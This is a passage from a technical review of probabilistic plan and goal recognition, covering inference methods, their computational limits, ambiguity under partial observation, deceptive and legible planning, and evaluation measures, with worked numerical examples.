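Zhang and colleagues emphasise the top-three figures, but the earlier program gives only one answer, so the fair comparison is with the three-stage model's top answer. On that measure, the three-stage model is clearly better early in the plan and clearly worse later. When the researchers also removed a fifth of the actions at random, its early advantage nearly vanished. At the first point, it was right in 4.9 per cent of cases, compared with 4.0 per cent for the earlier program. At the last point, it was right in 66 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for the earlier program.

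The later deficit may be due more to the test than to the three-stage model. Planners produced the test plans and chose optimal ones, as the earlier program assumes an agent will. The three-stage model assumes that an agent chooses more freely, as a person cooking dinner presumably would. A test with real cooks could show whether this difference explains the deficit.

Early in the plan, most errors arise before the program calculates any probabilities. With a fifth of the plan visible, the true goal was among the five candidates only 22 per cent of the time, so no ranking could have found it otherwise. Even with four fifths visible, an average of about three candidates still fitted the observations. A ranked list is then more useful than a single answer, and the three-stage model's top three included the true goal 96 per cent of the time.

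The second set of problems, called Monroe, has ten kinds of goal and plans of about ten actions. After a tenth of the plan, usually one action, the true goal was in the new program's top three 65 per cent of the time, while the earlier program's single answer was right 30 per cent of the time. After two tenths the figures were 90 and 65 per cent, and from three tenths onwards both programs were always right. The results exclude problems that took the earlier program more than 500 seconds.

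These tests scored only the goals. A recogniser could predict the next action by applying the averaging rule to the candidates, but it should use each candidate's set of actions $N^+$ rather than the single ordered plan $\pi^+$. For instance, after the operator opens panel 2, using $\pi^+$ gives a probability of 1 to one of the two experiments being shut off next, while using $N^+$ gives each a probability of 1/2.

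## Keeping the computation manageable

Averaging over every hypothesis about an agent's goals, methods and progress is easy with three hypotheses, but real problems have far more. If a driver's plan has six levels, from a general intention down to a turn of the wheel, with ten possibilities at each level, there are a million combinations. Including three preferred speeds, three exits and two temperaments raises the total to 18 million. The recogniser also receives a new position for every car each second, so a network with a node for every observation keeps growing throughout the drive.

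Computing exact probabilities in a Bayesian network is *NP-hard*, meaning that every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case. *Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model* (Bui, Venkatesh and West, 2002) notes that approximating them to a guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard. Practical recognisers therefore exploit special features of plans or accept approximate answers with no guaranteed accuracy.

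### Carrying forward a summary of the past

A *dynamic Bayesian network* deals with the stream of observations. It consists of copies of one small network, one for each moment, with arrows from each copy to the next. The model assumes that the present state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. The recogniser can then discard old copies as long as it keeps a *belief state*, which is the joint probability distribution over the present variables given everything observed so far. If $B_t(s)$ is the belief in state $s$ and $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation, the update is

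$$B_{t+1}(s') \propto P(o_{t+1} \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s)\,B_t(s)$$

The sum moves the old belief forward one step, and the likelihood then corrects it. An update takes no longer after an hour of driving than after a minute.

The difficulty is the size of $B_t$. If a driver's traits stayed independent, the recogniser could store a separate distribution for each, but observations make them dependent. Suppose half of all drivers are in a hurry, half are aggressive, and the two traits are initially independent. In a given situation, drivers with at least one of the traits overtake half the time, and drivers with neither overtake one time in ten. After the recogniser sees a driver overtake, each trait has a probability of 0.625. But the probability that the driver is aggressive is 0.83 if the driver isn't in a hurry and 0.5 if they are. The recogniser can't store this dependence as two separate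 probabilities, so it needs the full joint distribution, which doubles in size with each yes-or-no trait.

Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, showed how quickly this happens. In their example, the variables start out independent and have only a few arrows between them, yet they are all correlated by the third time step, or by the second if evidence is coming in. Pynadath and Wellman calculated that a dynamic network for their 2000 traffic model would need a belief state with more than $10^{25}$ entries, which would take up more than ten trillion terabytes at one byte per entry.

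Boyen and Koller's remedy is to store separate distributions anyway. After each update, the program replaces the joint distribution with a product of smaller ones and carries that forward. The errors might seem bound to pile up, but randomness in the process wears them away. Let the *mixing rate* $\gamma$ be the smallest overlap between the possible futures of any two states:

$$\gamma = \min_{i,k} \sum_j \min\big(P(j \mid i),\, P(j \mid k)\big)$$

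Boyen and Koller proved that moving forward one step multiplies the discrepancy between the true and approximate beliefs by at most $1 - \gamma$. If a driver's mood switches between calm and impatient with probability 0.1 at each step, $\gamma$ is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so each step removes at least a fifth of the error. If each approximation adds at most $\varepsilon$, the expected total error never exceeds $\varepsilon/0.2 = 5\varepsilon$. On two practical networks, the method was orders of magnitude faster than exact inference and only slightly less accurate.

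The guarantee is less useful for plans, because an intended exit doesn't change at random from one second to the next. Two drivers with different exits have no future state in common, so $\gamma$ is zero and the theorem puts no limit on the accumulated error. Pynadath and Wellman mention this kind of approximation as a possible solution for agents with more complicated minds, and it may work well there, but it would need testing.

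### Plans as grammar rules

Pynadath and Wellman's own solution was to restrict the model until the summary became small. Their *probabilistic state-dependent grammar* treats a plan as a phrase that expands into smaller phrases, much as a sentence expands into a subject and a predicate. An ordinary probabilistic grammar gives each rule a fixed probability. Here the probability depends on the current state, which includes the traffic and the driver's hidden traits. Pynadath and Wellman give a simplified grammar for the highway. The probabilities below are invented, for a driver in the middle lane behind a slow car with both sides clear:

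| Rule | Probability in this state |
|---|---|
| Drive → Stay, Drive | 0.40 |
| Drive → Left, Drive | 0.10 |
| Drive → Right, Drive | 0.05 |
| Drive → Pass, Drive | 0.45 |
| Drive → Exit | 0 |
| Pass → Left, Right | 0.90 |
| Pass → Right, Left | 0.10 |

In every state, the probabilities of the rules for Drive add up to 1, and so do those for Pass. In the left lane, for example, the rule for moving left has probability zero, so the probabilities of the others add up to 1. A separate table gives the probability of each new state, including the positions of the other cars, after each action.

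When a driver passes a slow car on the left, Drive expands into Pass followed by more Drive, and Pass expands into Left followed by Right. Left is an action, so the car changes lanes, and in the new state it is ahead of the slow car. Pass is still unfinished, so the driver goes on to Right without making a new choice. Once the car is back in the middle lane, Pass is complete and Drive expands again, using the probabilities for the car's current state.

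The recogniser observes only the changes of state and must infer the expansion from them. Before the car moves, it predicts Left with probability 0.10 + 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.505. When the car appears in the left lane, the explanation phase calculates how probable this change was under each action, then works up the hierarchy to find how probable it was under each plan. A pass now has probability 0.405 / 0.505, or about 0.80, and a single lane change has about 0.20.

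The prediction phase works down from the top of the hierarchy. An unfinished plan moves on to its next step, and a finished plan is replaced by a new one chosen for the new state. A passing driver will therefore move right. Suppose a driver who only wanted the left lane moves right with probability 0.15 and otherwise stays there. With probabilities of 0.80 for passing and 0.20 for only wanting the left lane, the forecast for Right is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.83. Finally, the program updates its belief state. For each level of the hierarchy and each combination of hidden traits, it stores the probability of each plan, of each position within a rule, and of the plan finishing at this step.

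Much of the reduction in computation comes from keeping a separate table for each level. The full traffic model has 37 rules with at most three parts each, so there are up to 111 positions at each of six levels. A joint distribution over the levels would have up to $111^6$ combinations, almost two trillion, whereas separate tables have 6 × 111 = 666 entries. The program also ignores states that are inconsistent with the observations. The model has about $6 \times 10^{14}$ states, but the observations give everything except the driver's preferred speed, intended exit and aggressiveness, which leaves 18 possibilities. The tables therefore need roughly 12,000 entries (666 × 18).

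A full cycle took one second of processor time on a Sun workstation. A car at highway speed covers about 30 metres in that time, so this was just about fast enough to be useful.

The remaining computing time grows with the square of the number of hidden combinations, because the program considers a transition from each combination to every other. Another yes-or-no trait doubles the combinations and quadruples the time, so a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about five more traits in the same second. For traits that never change, a program could skip the impossible transitions, but each new trait would still double the work. If poor sensors meant the recogniser also had to allow for ten possible speeds and ten possible positions, the 18 combinations would become 1,800, and a cycle on the same workstation would take nearly three hours.

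The method also excludes some ordinary behaviour, such as doing two things at once. The traffic grammar works around this by alternating sideways moves with changes of speed, which works because the two have largely separate effects. Subplans must come in a fixed order, so the modeller has to write a rule for every possible order. An operator who can shut off experiments in any order needs two rules for two experiments and 120 for five. The program also cannot use direct evidence about a plan, such as a driver in a convoy announcing a lane change by radio. The announcement would create new dependencies in the belief state, which could make inference much slower.

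An ordinary parser is no substitute, because it usually requires a complete sentence, while a recogniser must produce an answer partway through the plan. Translating state-dependent rules into ordinary ones can also make the grammar much larger. When rules have up to three parts, the translation can multiply the grammar's size by the fourth power of the number of states, which is about $10^{59}$ for this model.

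### Sampling the hidden variables

Bui and colleagues' *abstract hidden Markov model* is closely related to the grammar, but represents plans as *policies*. A high-level policy gives the probability of choosing each lower-level policy in each state. The chosen policy runs until it stops, and the one above then chooses again or stops as well. The lowest level consists of single actions. In grammar terms, the only rules are "do Y, then continue with X" and "stop X". The observer sees the state through noisy sensors. Pynadath and Wellman's only suggestion for that case is to sum over all the possible states.

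A *particle filter* avoids that sum. The program keeps a set of weighted guesses, or particles, each with definite values for all the hidden variables. When an observation arrives, it extends each particle with a random draw from the model and multiplies the particle's weight by the likelihood of the observation given that particle's values. It can then resample, copying heavy particles and dropping light ones. The program estimates a plan's probability as the share of the total weight on particles with that plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' recogniser treats its simulated agents in much the same way.

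Particle filtering can miss rare plans. If one driver in a thousand has a certain plan and the program starts with 1,000 particles, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them includes that plan. Accuracy also tends to fall as the plan hierarchy gets deeper, because the program has to guess a plan at every level for each particle.

Bui and colleagues reduce both problems by sampling only the state and which policies have just ended, then calculating the probabilities of the policies exactly, a method called *Rao-Blackwellisation*. Each sample, or particle, contains a history of states and policy endings. Given that history, the levels of policies form a chain in which each depends directly only on its neighbours, so the exact calculation stays small.

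Suppose a plan has probability 0.8 in one of two equally likely states and 0.4 in the other. If a program samples both the state and the plan, each particle gives a yes or a no, with a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it samples only the state, each particle gives 0.8 or 0.4, with a variance of 0.04, so the program needs only a sixth as many particles for the same accuracy. Each of these particles also carries a probability for every plan, so a rare plan can't disappear just because no particle drew it.

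Bui and colleagues tested this on a simulated person walking through a building with eight rooms and four exits. Judging by their error curves, reducing the typical error in the inferred probabilities to 0.01 takes about 680 particles with an ordinary filter and 30 with theirs. Each of their particles took longer to process, but their method was still about eight times as efficient overall. On data from six cameras in a laboratory, a corridor and two offices, it was about five times as efficient and kept up with two observations a second. When someone stopped beside a computer, the program at first gave equal probabilities to using it and walking past, then settled on using it as the person stayed there.

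The two teams disagree about deep hierarchies. Pynadath and Wellman give a running time proportional to the number of levels. Bui and colleagues think the time for this exact method most likely grows exponentially, because the starting time of each plan is unknown. They proved that the plans above a given level are independent of those below it if the plan at that level, its starting time and its starting state are known, and they say that all three are necessary. Pynadath and Wellman cite a proof that their algorithm is correct, but their tables contain no starting times, so if Bui and colleagues are right, separate tables should lose some of the dependence between distant levels. The simplified highway grammar has too few levels for this to matter.

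### Listing the explanations

Both of these models allow only one top-level plan at a time, so they cannot represent a cook who alternates between making a salad and a pasta dish. PHATT, a program Geib and Goldman described in papers from 2003 and 2009, can follow interleaved plans. It infers goals by listing and weighing every explanation of the observations, a method called *weighted model counting*.

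*Comparing Plan Recognition Algorithms Through Standard Plan Libraries* (Mirsky, Galun and colleagues, 2022) describes how PHATT's list of explanations grows. For the first action, PHATT builds a partial plan for every goal that could begin with it, leaving later steps open. Each new action can fill an open step in an existing plan or start another plan. PHATT makes a separate copy of the explanation for each possibility, and drops any explanation that has no place for the action.

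The number of possible explanations can grow very quickly when an agent may be carrying out several copies of a plan at once. If nine observed actions all belong to one kind of plan and can come in any order, there are 21,147 ways to divide them among copies of it. *Assessing the Complexity of Plan Recognition* (Geib, 2004) analyses how many explanations any complete recogniser must consider for different kinds of plan library. In the worst case, the number is exponential. Recognising the plans of teams is harder still. *The Complexity of Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer, 2015) proves that even the one-step version of the problem is NP-complete if the number of agents can vary, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

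Geib and colleagues' string-rewriting program, Yappr, makes each copy cheaper. Instead of copying whole plans, it copies only the open steps, their order constraints and a record of the rules used. They compared it with PHATT on plans of nine actions from libraries with 100 possible goals. The average times, in milliseconds, depended heavily on how much the library said about order:

| Order of the steps within each part of a plan | PHATT | Yappr |
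|---|---|---|
| Completely fixed | 40.7 | 7.4 |
| Only the first step fixed | 19.3 | 6.6 |
| Only the last step fixed | 192.7 | 20.3 |
| No fixed order | Unfinished after several minutes | 15,728 |

A fixed first step helps because fewer actions can then start a new plan. When only the last step is fixed, explanations containing several copies of the same plan remain possible until the agent takes that step. Yappr considers as many explanations as PHATT does, so it delays the combinatorial explosion but doesn't prevent it. It is also less convenient for some questions, such as which method an agent is using to reach a goal, because it has to rebuild the full plans from its records.

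Much of PHATT's computation comes from its generality. Mirsky and colleagues compared it with SBR, a program that marks the observed actions on a single shared copy of the library. On a library of things students do in a statistics program, SBR returned two explanations after four actions, while PHATT returned 6,000 because it allows interleaving and can build plans that repeat themselves more deeply. In their tests with artificial libraries, interleaving made a difference in only 62 of 1,091 runs. Those tests are little evidence about people at home, but a designer who knows that an agent finishes one job before starting the next should use a program that assumes so.

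### Keeping only the best hypotheses

Most of the 21,147 explanations in the example are very improbable, because every extra copy of the plan adds another prior and more pending actions. A recogniser can drop these along the way, as Wimp3 did with improbable hypotheses, or generate only a few good explanations, as Zhang and colleagues' program does with its five candidate goals.

Dropping hypotheses makes the remaining ones look too certain. If the explanations a recogniser keeps have 60 per cent of the total weight, rescaling their weights to add up to 1 overstates each probability by two thirds. The recogniser may also drop an explanation that later actions would have made the best one.

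A safer method tracks how much weight could be missing. According to *SLIM* (2017), a paper about another recogniser, Kabanza and colleagues extended Yappr in 2013 to calculate upper and lower bounds on each goal's probability and use them to cut down the search. Suppose the explanations found so far have a weight of 0.06 for one goal and 0.02 for another, and the remaining explanations can add at most 0.01 in total. The first goal's probability is then between 0.06 / 0.09 (about 0.67) and 0.07 / 0.09 (about 0.78). A program that acts whenever the probability is above 0.5 can stop searching.

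### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on whether the agent works on several things at once. If it does, the recogniser needs something like PHATT or Yappr, preferably with a library that fixes the order of as many steps as possible. Mirsky and colleagues' libraries omit the preconditions and effects of actions, however, so this approach suits a kitchen or a control room better than a highway, where a driver's actions depend largely on the surrounding traffic. If the agent has one main plan, a state-dependent grammar works well when the recogniser can observe nearly everything except a few traits. Sampling is more practical when the sensors are noisy or the hierarchy is deep.

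How accurate the inference needs to be depends on the decision it informs. Someone looking for a rare but dangerous plan should avoid ordinary particle filters and aggressive pruning, since both are most likely to lose that plan. For a driver deciding whether to leave a gap, a sampling error of 0.01 is too small to matter if the model's probabilities are rough guesses about how often people overtake. The computing time would then be better used on a more realistic model of the other driver.

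## What partial observation leaves undecided

More computing time can't recover information that the observations don't contain. A recogniser that calculates every posterior exactly may still find that several plans fit, for four different reasons:

| What is missing | Example on the highway | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The action itself, when the recogniser sees only its effects | A car slows down, but the driver may have braked or only eased off | A more direct sign, such as brake lights |
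| Some of the actions | A lorry hides the car while it changes lanes and comes back | A second camera, or an estimate of how often the recogniser misses things |
| The driver's beliefs and preferences | A driver stays behind a slow car, either content to be there or convinced that the left lane is blocked | Behaviour in other situations, a question, or an assumption |
| The rest of the plan | A car has moved right, which may be the first half of a pass | Time |

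Each gap needs its own remedy. A better camera will catch the brake lights, but it won't show what the driver wants.

### Actions seen indirectly or not at all

When a recogniser sees only an effect $e$, it has to add up the actions that could have produced it:

$$P(e \mid \pi) = \sum_a P(e \mid a)\,P(a \mid \pi)$$

Suppose drivers who are about to exit brake 60 per cent of the time and ease off the accelerator 30 per cent of the time, while drivers who only want more distance from the car ahead brake 20 per cent of the time and ease off 70 per cent. Both actions slow the car, so slowing down has a probability of 0.9 under either plan and does not help tell them apart. Seeing the brake lights would favour the exit by 3 to 1. According to Huber and colleagues, a recogniser often has only indirect evidence, because some actions may be impossible to observe.

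Their evidence nodes keep an action separate from the observation of it. The table for such a node is a *sensor model*, which gives the probability of a sighting if the action took place and if it didn't. It matters most when the recogniser sees nothing. Let plan A require a step that plan B lacks, let the two have equal priors, and suppose that an agent with plan A would have taken the step by now. If the recogniser detects a proportion $d$ of such steps and has not seen one, then

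$$P(A \mid \text{not seen}) = \frac{1-d}{(1-d)+1}$$

The probability of A falls from 0.5 to 0.09 when $d$ is 90 per cent, but only to 0.41 when $d$ is 30 per cent. A recogniser without a sensor model in effect sets $d$ to 100 per cent and rejects A outright. The inference about the space-station operator who never started the oxygen generator depended on the recogniser observing every action.

Sensors also report steps that didn't happen. If a sensor reports the step 5 per cent of the time when it didn't happen, a report favours A by 18 to 1 when $d$ is 90 per cent and by 6 to 1 when $d$ is 30 per cent. A poor sensor's reports can therefore be decent evidence, even though the lack of a report is very weak evidence.

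A recogniser often misses several steps for the same reason. Suppose A and B start out equally likely, and A requires three steps that B lacks. If the recogniser has an independent 30 per cent chance of detecting each step, seeing none of them lowers the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.26. But if a single lorry can block the view of all three, so that they are either all seen or all missed, the three misses count as one and the probability falls only to 0.41.

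The agent may also not have reached the step yet. If half of the agents with plan A would have taken it by now, the probability of A falls only to 0.35, even when $d$ is 90 per cent.

### Plans with the same opening

Even with perfect sensors, a recogniser can't distinguish two plans that have not yet diverged. If agents with either plan are equally likely to begin with the same actions, as in the example of Jack at the airport, the odds stay at their prior value however many of those actions the recogniser sees. The odds change only if those actions are more likely under one plan, as the move to the right was more likely under a shift in the three-node highway example.

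An observer who controls the surroundings can make agents reveal their goals sooner. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, introduced a measure of how long an agent can act before its goal has to show, which they call *worst case distinctiveness*. It is the length of the longest sequence of actions that begins an optimal plan for at least two goals:

$$wcd = \max\{\,|\pi| : \pi \text{ begins an optimal plan for two or more goals}\,\}$$

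In their example, a passenger enters an airport hall with domestic gates on one side of the far end and international gates on the other. The shortest route to either takes four steps forward and two sideways. A passenger can walk straight ahead for four steps without revealing which gates they are heading for, so the measure is 4. A single barrier in front of the entrance makes everyone turn immediately, which reduces the measure to 0 without lengthening the shortest route to either set of gates. A long, separate exit lane on a highway has a similar effect, because a driver who has entered it is clearly not overtaking.

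The measure describes the worst case. If the hall has no other obstacles, there are 15 shortest routes to each set of gates, and a passenger who chose one at random would take only 1.3 steps forward on average before turning. A security officer may need the worst-case guarantee, but someone directing passengers may care more about the average.

To calculate the measure with an ordinary planner, Keren and colleagues use two agents, one for each goal, and count each step they take together as slightly less than a full step. The total reduction is always less than one step, so neither agent takes a longer route to gain it. They therefore stay together for as long as their shortest routes allow, and the measure is the number of steps they take together. With more than two goals, the program repeats this for every pair and takes the largest result.

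A second program looks for actions to forbid without making any goal harder to reach. It considers only actions in the two optimal plans that share the longest opening, since forbidding anything else would leave both plans available and the measure unchanged. Within half an hour per problem, it found an improvement in 47 per cent of the problems on one kind of grid but in only 9 per cent of those that involved spelling words with blocks. Many environments evidently can't be made more revealing without making some goal harder to reach.

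These results assume optimal agents and complete observation. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) relaxed both assumptions in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*. If passengers may waste two steps, the measure for the hall rises from 4 to 6, because someone can walk to the far side, take a step towards one set of gates and step back without ruling out either set. Reducing the measure to 0 then takes three barriers. With optimal passengers, one barrier and no sensors beside the entrance, the measure is 1, because the passenger has already made a turn that fits only one goal but the recogniser hasn't seen it. One more sensor would let the recogniser see that turn.

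### What complete behaviour leaves open

Even if a recogniser observes everything an agent does from start to finish, any number of times, it may still be unable to infer what the agent believes and wants.

As the student's search for lunch showed, one action can fit several combinations of belief and desire, and seeing it again doesn't separate them. Suppose a driver behind a slow car can't see the left lane well. If the lane is free, pulling out gains $G$. If it isn't, the driver has to brake and drop back, which loses $L$. With $p$ as the driver's probability that the lane is free, a rational driver pulls out when

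$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{G}{L} > 1$$

One driver thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that the lane is free, but would dislike dropping back twice as much as they would enjoy passing. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of enjoyment to dislike gives 4 × 1/2 = 2. Another driver thinks the odds are even, but would enjoy passing twice as much as they would dislike dropping back, which gives 1 × 2 = 2. Both pull out, and will do so every time the situation recurs.

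A different situation can distinguish them. On a stretch where any driver can tell that the odds are even, the cautious driver's product falls to 1/2, so that driver stays put, while the other still pulls out. This inference requires knowing what drivers believe on that stretch, so varied contexts help most when some of them leave little doubt about the agent's beliefs.

They don't help with the ambiguity between what an agent wants and how well it plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function $R$, which says what it wants, and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy $\dot\pi = p(R)$, the agent's choice of action in every situation. Even an observer with complete data learns only $\dot\pi$. For any policy and any reward function at all, some planner connects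 them, if only one that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. A driver who overtakes every slow car could therefore fit any of these descriptions:

| What the driver wants | How the driver chooses |
|---|---|
| To get ahead | Well |
| To stay behind | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | By a fixed habit of overtaking slow cars |
| To do exactly what the driver in fact does | By taking the most rewarding action at each moment |

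All four predict the same actions in every situation, so even a lifetime of driving leaves the odds between them at their prior value.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that giving simpler explanations a higher prior doesn't single out the sensible one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair $(p, R)$. Anyone who has a program for the sensible pair can run it to get the policy, then add a few lines to construct the pair in either of the last two rows, so the programs for those pairs are never much longer than the one for the simplest possible explanation. The second row needs only two minus signs, one on the planner and one on the reward function, so it is about as simple as the first.

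They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to describe every human bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. All of the results depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible pair was a single character. But the argument about minus signs is hard to escape, because it requires only a language in which negation adds little to a program's length.

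The Boltzmann rule offers one way to resolve this ambiguity. Its weights have the form $e^{-\beta c}$, which stays the same if $\beta$ and all the costs change sign together. Requiring $\beta$ to be positive therefore rules out the possibility that the driver wants to stay behind and plans as badly as possible. No observation of the driver could justify this requirement, though hardly anyone would object to it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such requirements *normative assumptions*. They point out that people routinely agree about what others want and when those others are being irrational, so people must share assumptions of this kind.

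The problem doesn't affect predictions of whether the car will change lanes, since every row gives the same forecast. But a program that helps the driver can't ignore it, because it would need to make room for the driver in the first row to pass and block the way for the driver in the second.

Asking the driver doesn't remove the need for an assumption. An answer is one more piece of behaviour, and a driver who always chose the worst option would presumably give the most misleading answer. Communication works because people mostly mean what they say, and the modeller has to assume this. Given that assumption, asking can fill the other gaps with very little effort. An airport can find out where a passenger is going before they take a step by asking to see a boarding pass. Huber and colleagues present plan recognition as a substitute for explicit communication when that is impossible, expensive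 or risky.

### Predicting an agent in a new situation

An observer who assumes that an agent is rational and knows what it wants may still be unable to predict its next choice without knowing its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility according to its own causal model of the world. They assume that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer has watched the agent, and ask what this implies about its decisions in other environments.

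In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and tries to cure as many patients as possible. There are five equally common types of patient. Two of the types have a certain level of blood pressure, which I will call level 1 in the table below, and the other three have level 0:

| Patients | Model of the world | Share cured by treatment 0 | Share cured by treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
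| Original mix of levels | Either | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Everyone at level 1 | First | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Everyone at level 1 | Second | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The lower rows describe patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The two models match on everything the observer has seen, including how each treatment works for patients who are naturally at level 1. They differ on the other three types of patient, whose blood pressure the drug would change. An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0.

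The first theorem in the paper gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision. In this simple case, an observer works out the range of expected success the AI might assign to each treatment, and can rule out a treatment only if its whole range lies below the other's. Patients naturally at level 1 make up 0.4 of the total, and treatment 1 cures all of them. The AI might believe that treatment 1 would cure none of the rest or all of them, so its range is 0.4 to 1. Treatment 0 cures half of the patients at level 1, and the AI might again believe that it would cure none or all of the rest, so its range is 0.2 to 0.8. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

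The width of each range is the share of past cases that differ from the new situation. If 90 per cent of patients had already been at level 1, each range would be 0.1 wide. If the ranges were then, for example, 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.7 to 0.8, the observer could be certain of the AI's choice.

Bellot and colleagues also prove that watching a competent agent in several environments tightens the limits, since the observer can use the best limit from each. If the agent learns that part of the environment has changed but not how, no amount of past behaviour rules anything out. Allowing the AI's model to be slightly inaccurate, or letting it pursue something only correlated with the cure rate, widens the ranges, while knowing more about which variables affect which narrows them.

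These are worst-case limits over every possible model of the world. A Bayesian recogniser would instead put a prior on the models. If it gave the first model a probability of 0.7, it would predict treatment 1 with probability 0.7. This forecast is legitimate but comes entirely from the prior, and no further data from the original patients could improve it. The same applies to a recogniser that has watched a driver only on dry roads and has to predict what they will do on ice.

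### Agents that hide or reveal their plans

An agent that knows it is being observed can deliberately make its goal harder to infer. In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina imagine a convoy taking an important passenger to one of five destinations while an observer tries to work out which, so that it can send an assassin there. The convoy can *show the false* by making another destination look more likely than the real one, or *hide the real* by keeping several destinations equally plausible.

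Their observer uses a version of Ramírez and Geffner's cost differences that needs only the convoy's current position. It compares the cost of reaching each destination from there with the cost from the start, and favours the destination with the lowest difference. Near the real destination, deception has to end. Let $a$ be the cost from the start to the real destination, $b$ the cost from the start to a decoy, and $c$ the cost between the two. At a point on the way from the real destination to the decoy, at cost $r$ from the real one, the two are equally likely when

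$$r - a = (c - r) - b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{c + a - b}{2}$$

If the real destination is 10 from the start, the decoy is 12 from the start, and the two are 6 apart, then $r$ is 2, and the convoy can keep the observer unsure which destination is real until it is 2 from the real one. A decoy 8 from the start would give an $r$ of 4. A decoy directly beyond the real destination, 16 from the start, gives an $r$ of 0, because every step towards one is also a step towards the other. With several decoys, the convoy should use the one with the smallest $r$.

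On 50 problems based on maps from computer games, the shortest paths had an average cost of 215.9. Going to the decoy first and then turning back deceived the observer at every point tested outside this radius, but raised the average cost to 375.2. A planner that avoided every position where the real destination looked most likely was equally deceptive, with an average cost of 248.7, only 15 per cent more than the shortest path. An observer therefore can't conclude that an agent is honest because its route looks efficient. *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, by Price, Pereira and colleagues, extends deceptive planning from routes to planning problems in general.

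Masters and Sardina assume a naive observer who doesn't expect deception. A person who watched the convoy drive past the decoy without stopping would realise it was going elsewhere. Their recogniser doesn't take the route into account, so it would still rate the decoy as the most likely destination for a while.

A recogniser can allow for deception by including it among the hypotheses. Suppose a convoy has two equally likely destinations. An honest convoy sets off towards its true destination 90 per cent of the time, and a deceptive one does so 10 per cent of the time. If every convoy is honest, the probability that a convoy is going where it seems to be heading is 0.9. If 30 per cent are deceptive, the probability falls to 0.66. If half are, the direction is no evidence of the destination, and the recogniser has to rely on priors, context and the physical limits on what the convoy can do.

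The barriers in the airport hall set limits of that kind. If passengers can waste at most two steps, three barriers reveal a passenger's goal at the first step, even if the passenger is trying to hide it. But if the agent can take longer detours, a more revealing layout may backfire because, as Masters and Sardina note, it also lets a deceiver point clearly at the wrong goal earlier.

Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka's *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior* deals with the many adversaries who don't know or care that anyone is watching. Nobody can list every plan an attacker might use, so their system has a library of normal behaviour and raises an alarm when nothing in it fits the observed behaviour.

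Harmful plans are rare and seldom the most probable explanation, so an observer can rank explanations by expected cost instead of by probability alone. Suppose a sequence of computer commands is routine with probability 0.99 and an attempt to crash the system with probability 0.01. If a crash would cost 10,000, the expected cost is 100. A check that costs 5 and would prevent the crash is therefore worthwhile, even if the observer hasn't settled which explanation is right.

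A cooperative agent can instead choose a *legible* plan, one whose goal is easy to distinguish from the alternatives. In the original airport hall, a passenger can do this by turning towards the right gates at the first step, and still take a shortest route. Persiani and Hellström generate many plans for a goal and run a goal recogniser on the opening steps of each to see how close the probability it assigns to the true goal is to 1. They average the results over the whole plan, subtract a penalty for length, and choose the plan with the best score.

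The agent has to judge the legibility of its behaviour by what the observer sees, not by what it sees itself. In one example, a robot searches a building while a commander follows its position on a map that shows no obstacles. Going round an obstacle could look to the commander like heading for a different room, so the robot goes over some obstacles instead, a less efficient route that keeps it away from the other rooms.

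The table compares the chosen plans with the shortest ones when the observer sees every action in full. A legibility of 2 means that the plan scored twice as high as the shortest plan:

| Task | Legibility, no penalty for length | Length, no penalty | Legibility, small penalty | Length, small penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering packages | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Spelling with blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
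| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Computer intrusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without a penalty, the planner pads some plans with repeated actions that do nothing but signal the goal. A small penalty removes most of this padding in package delivery and keeps a useful part of the gain. The observer in all these tests was a program, and Persiani and Hellström leave tests with people to future work.

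Missed observations can greatly reduce the gain. When the observer lost 80 per cent of the details of the actions, the gain for package delivery without a length penalty fell from 3.08 to 1.15. For computer intrusion it rose slightly, from 1.00 to 1.16, possibly because more of the actions in that task are specific to one goal, so the few details the observer sees still identify the goal.

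## Testing a recogniser and detecting a wrong model of the agent

When the observations fit several plans, a recogniser should spread its probability across them. The plan it ranks as most probable will then often be wrong even if its model of the agent is right, so testing has to cover the probabilities as well as the top-ranked plan.

### How often and how early the true plan ranks first

The most common measure is how often the recogniser ranks the true plan or goal first. Ties for first place can inflate this measure. Gusmão and colleagues point out that a recogniser that always returned every candidate would have perfect accuracy, so they also measured precision.

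A program that helps the agent, or competes with it, needs the recogniser's answer before the agent has finished. *A Generalized Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Player Goal Recognition* (Min, Baikadi and colleagues, 2016) examines ways to measure how well a recogniser does this. A sequence of actions *converges* if the recogniser's last guess about it is correct, and the *convergence rate* is the share of sequences that converge. The *convergence point* is how far through a sequence the recogniser settles on the right goal, averaged over the sequences that converge.

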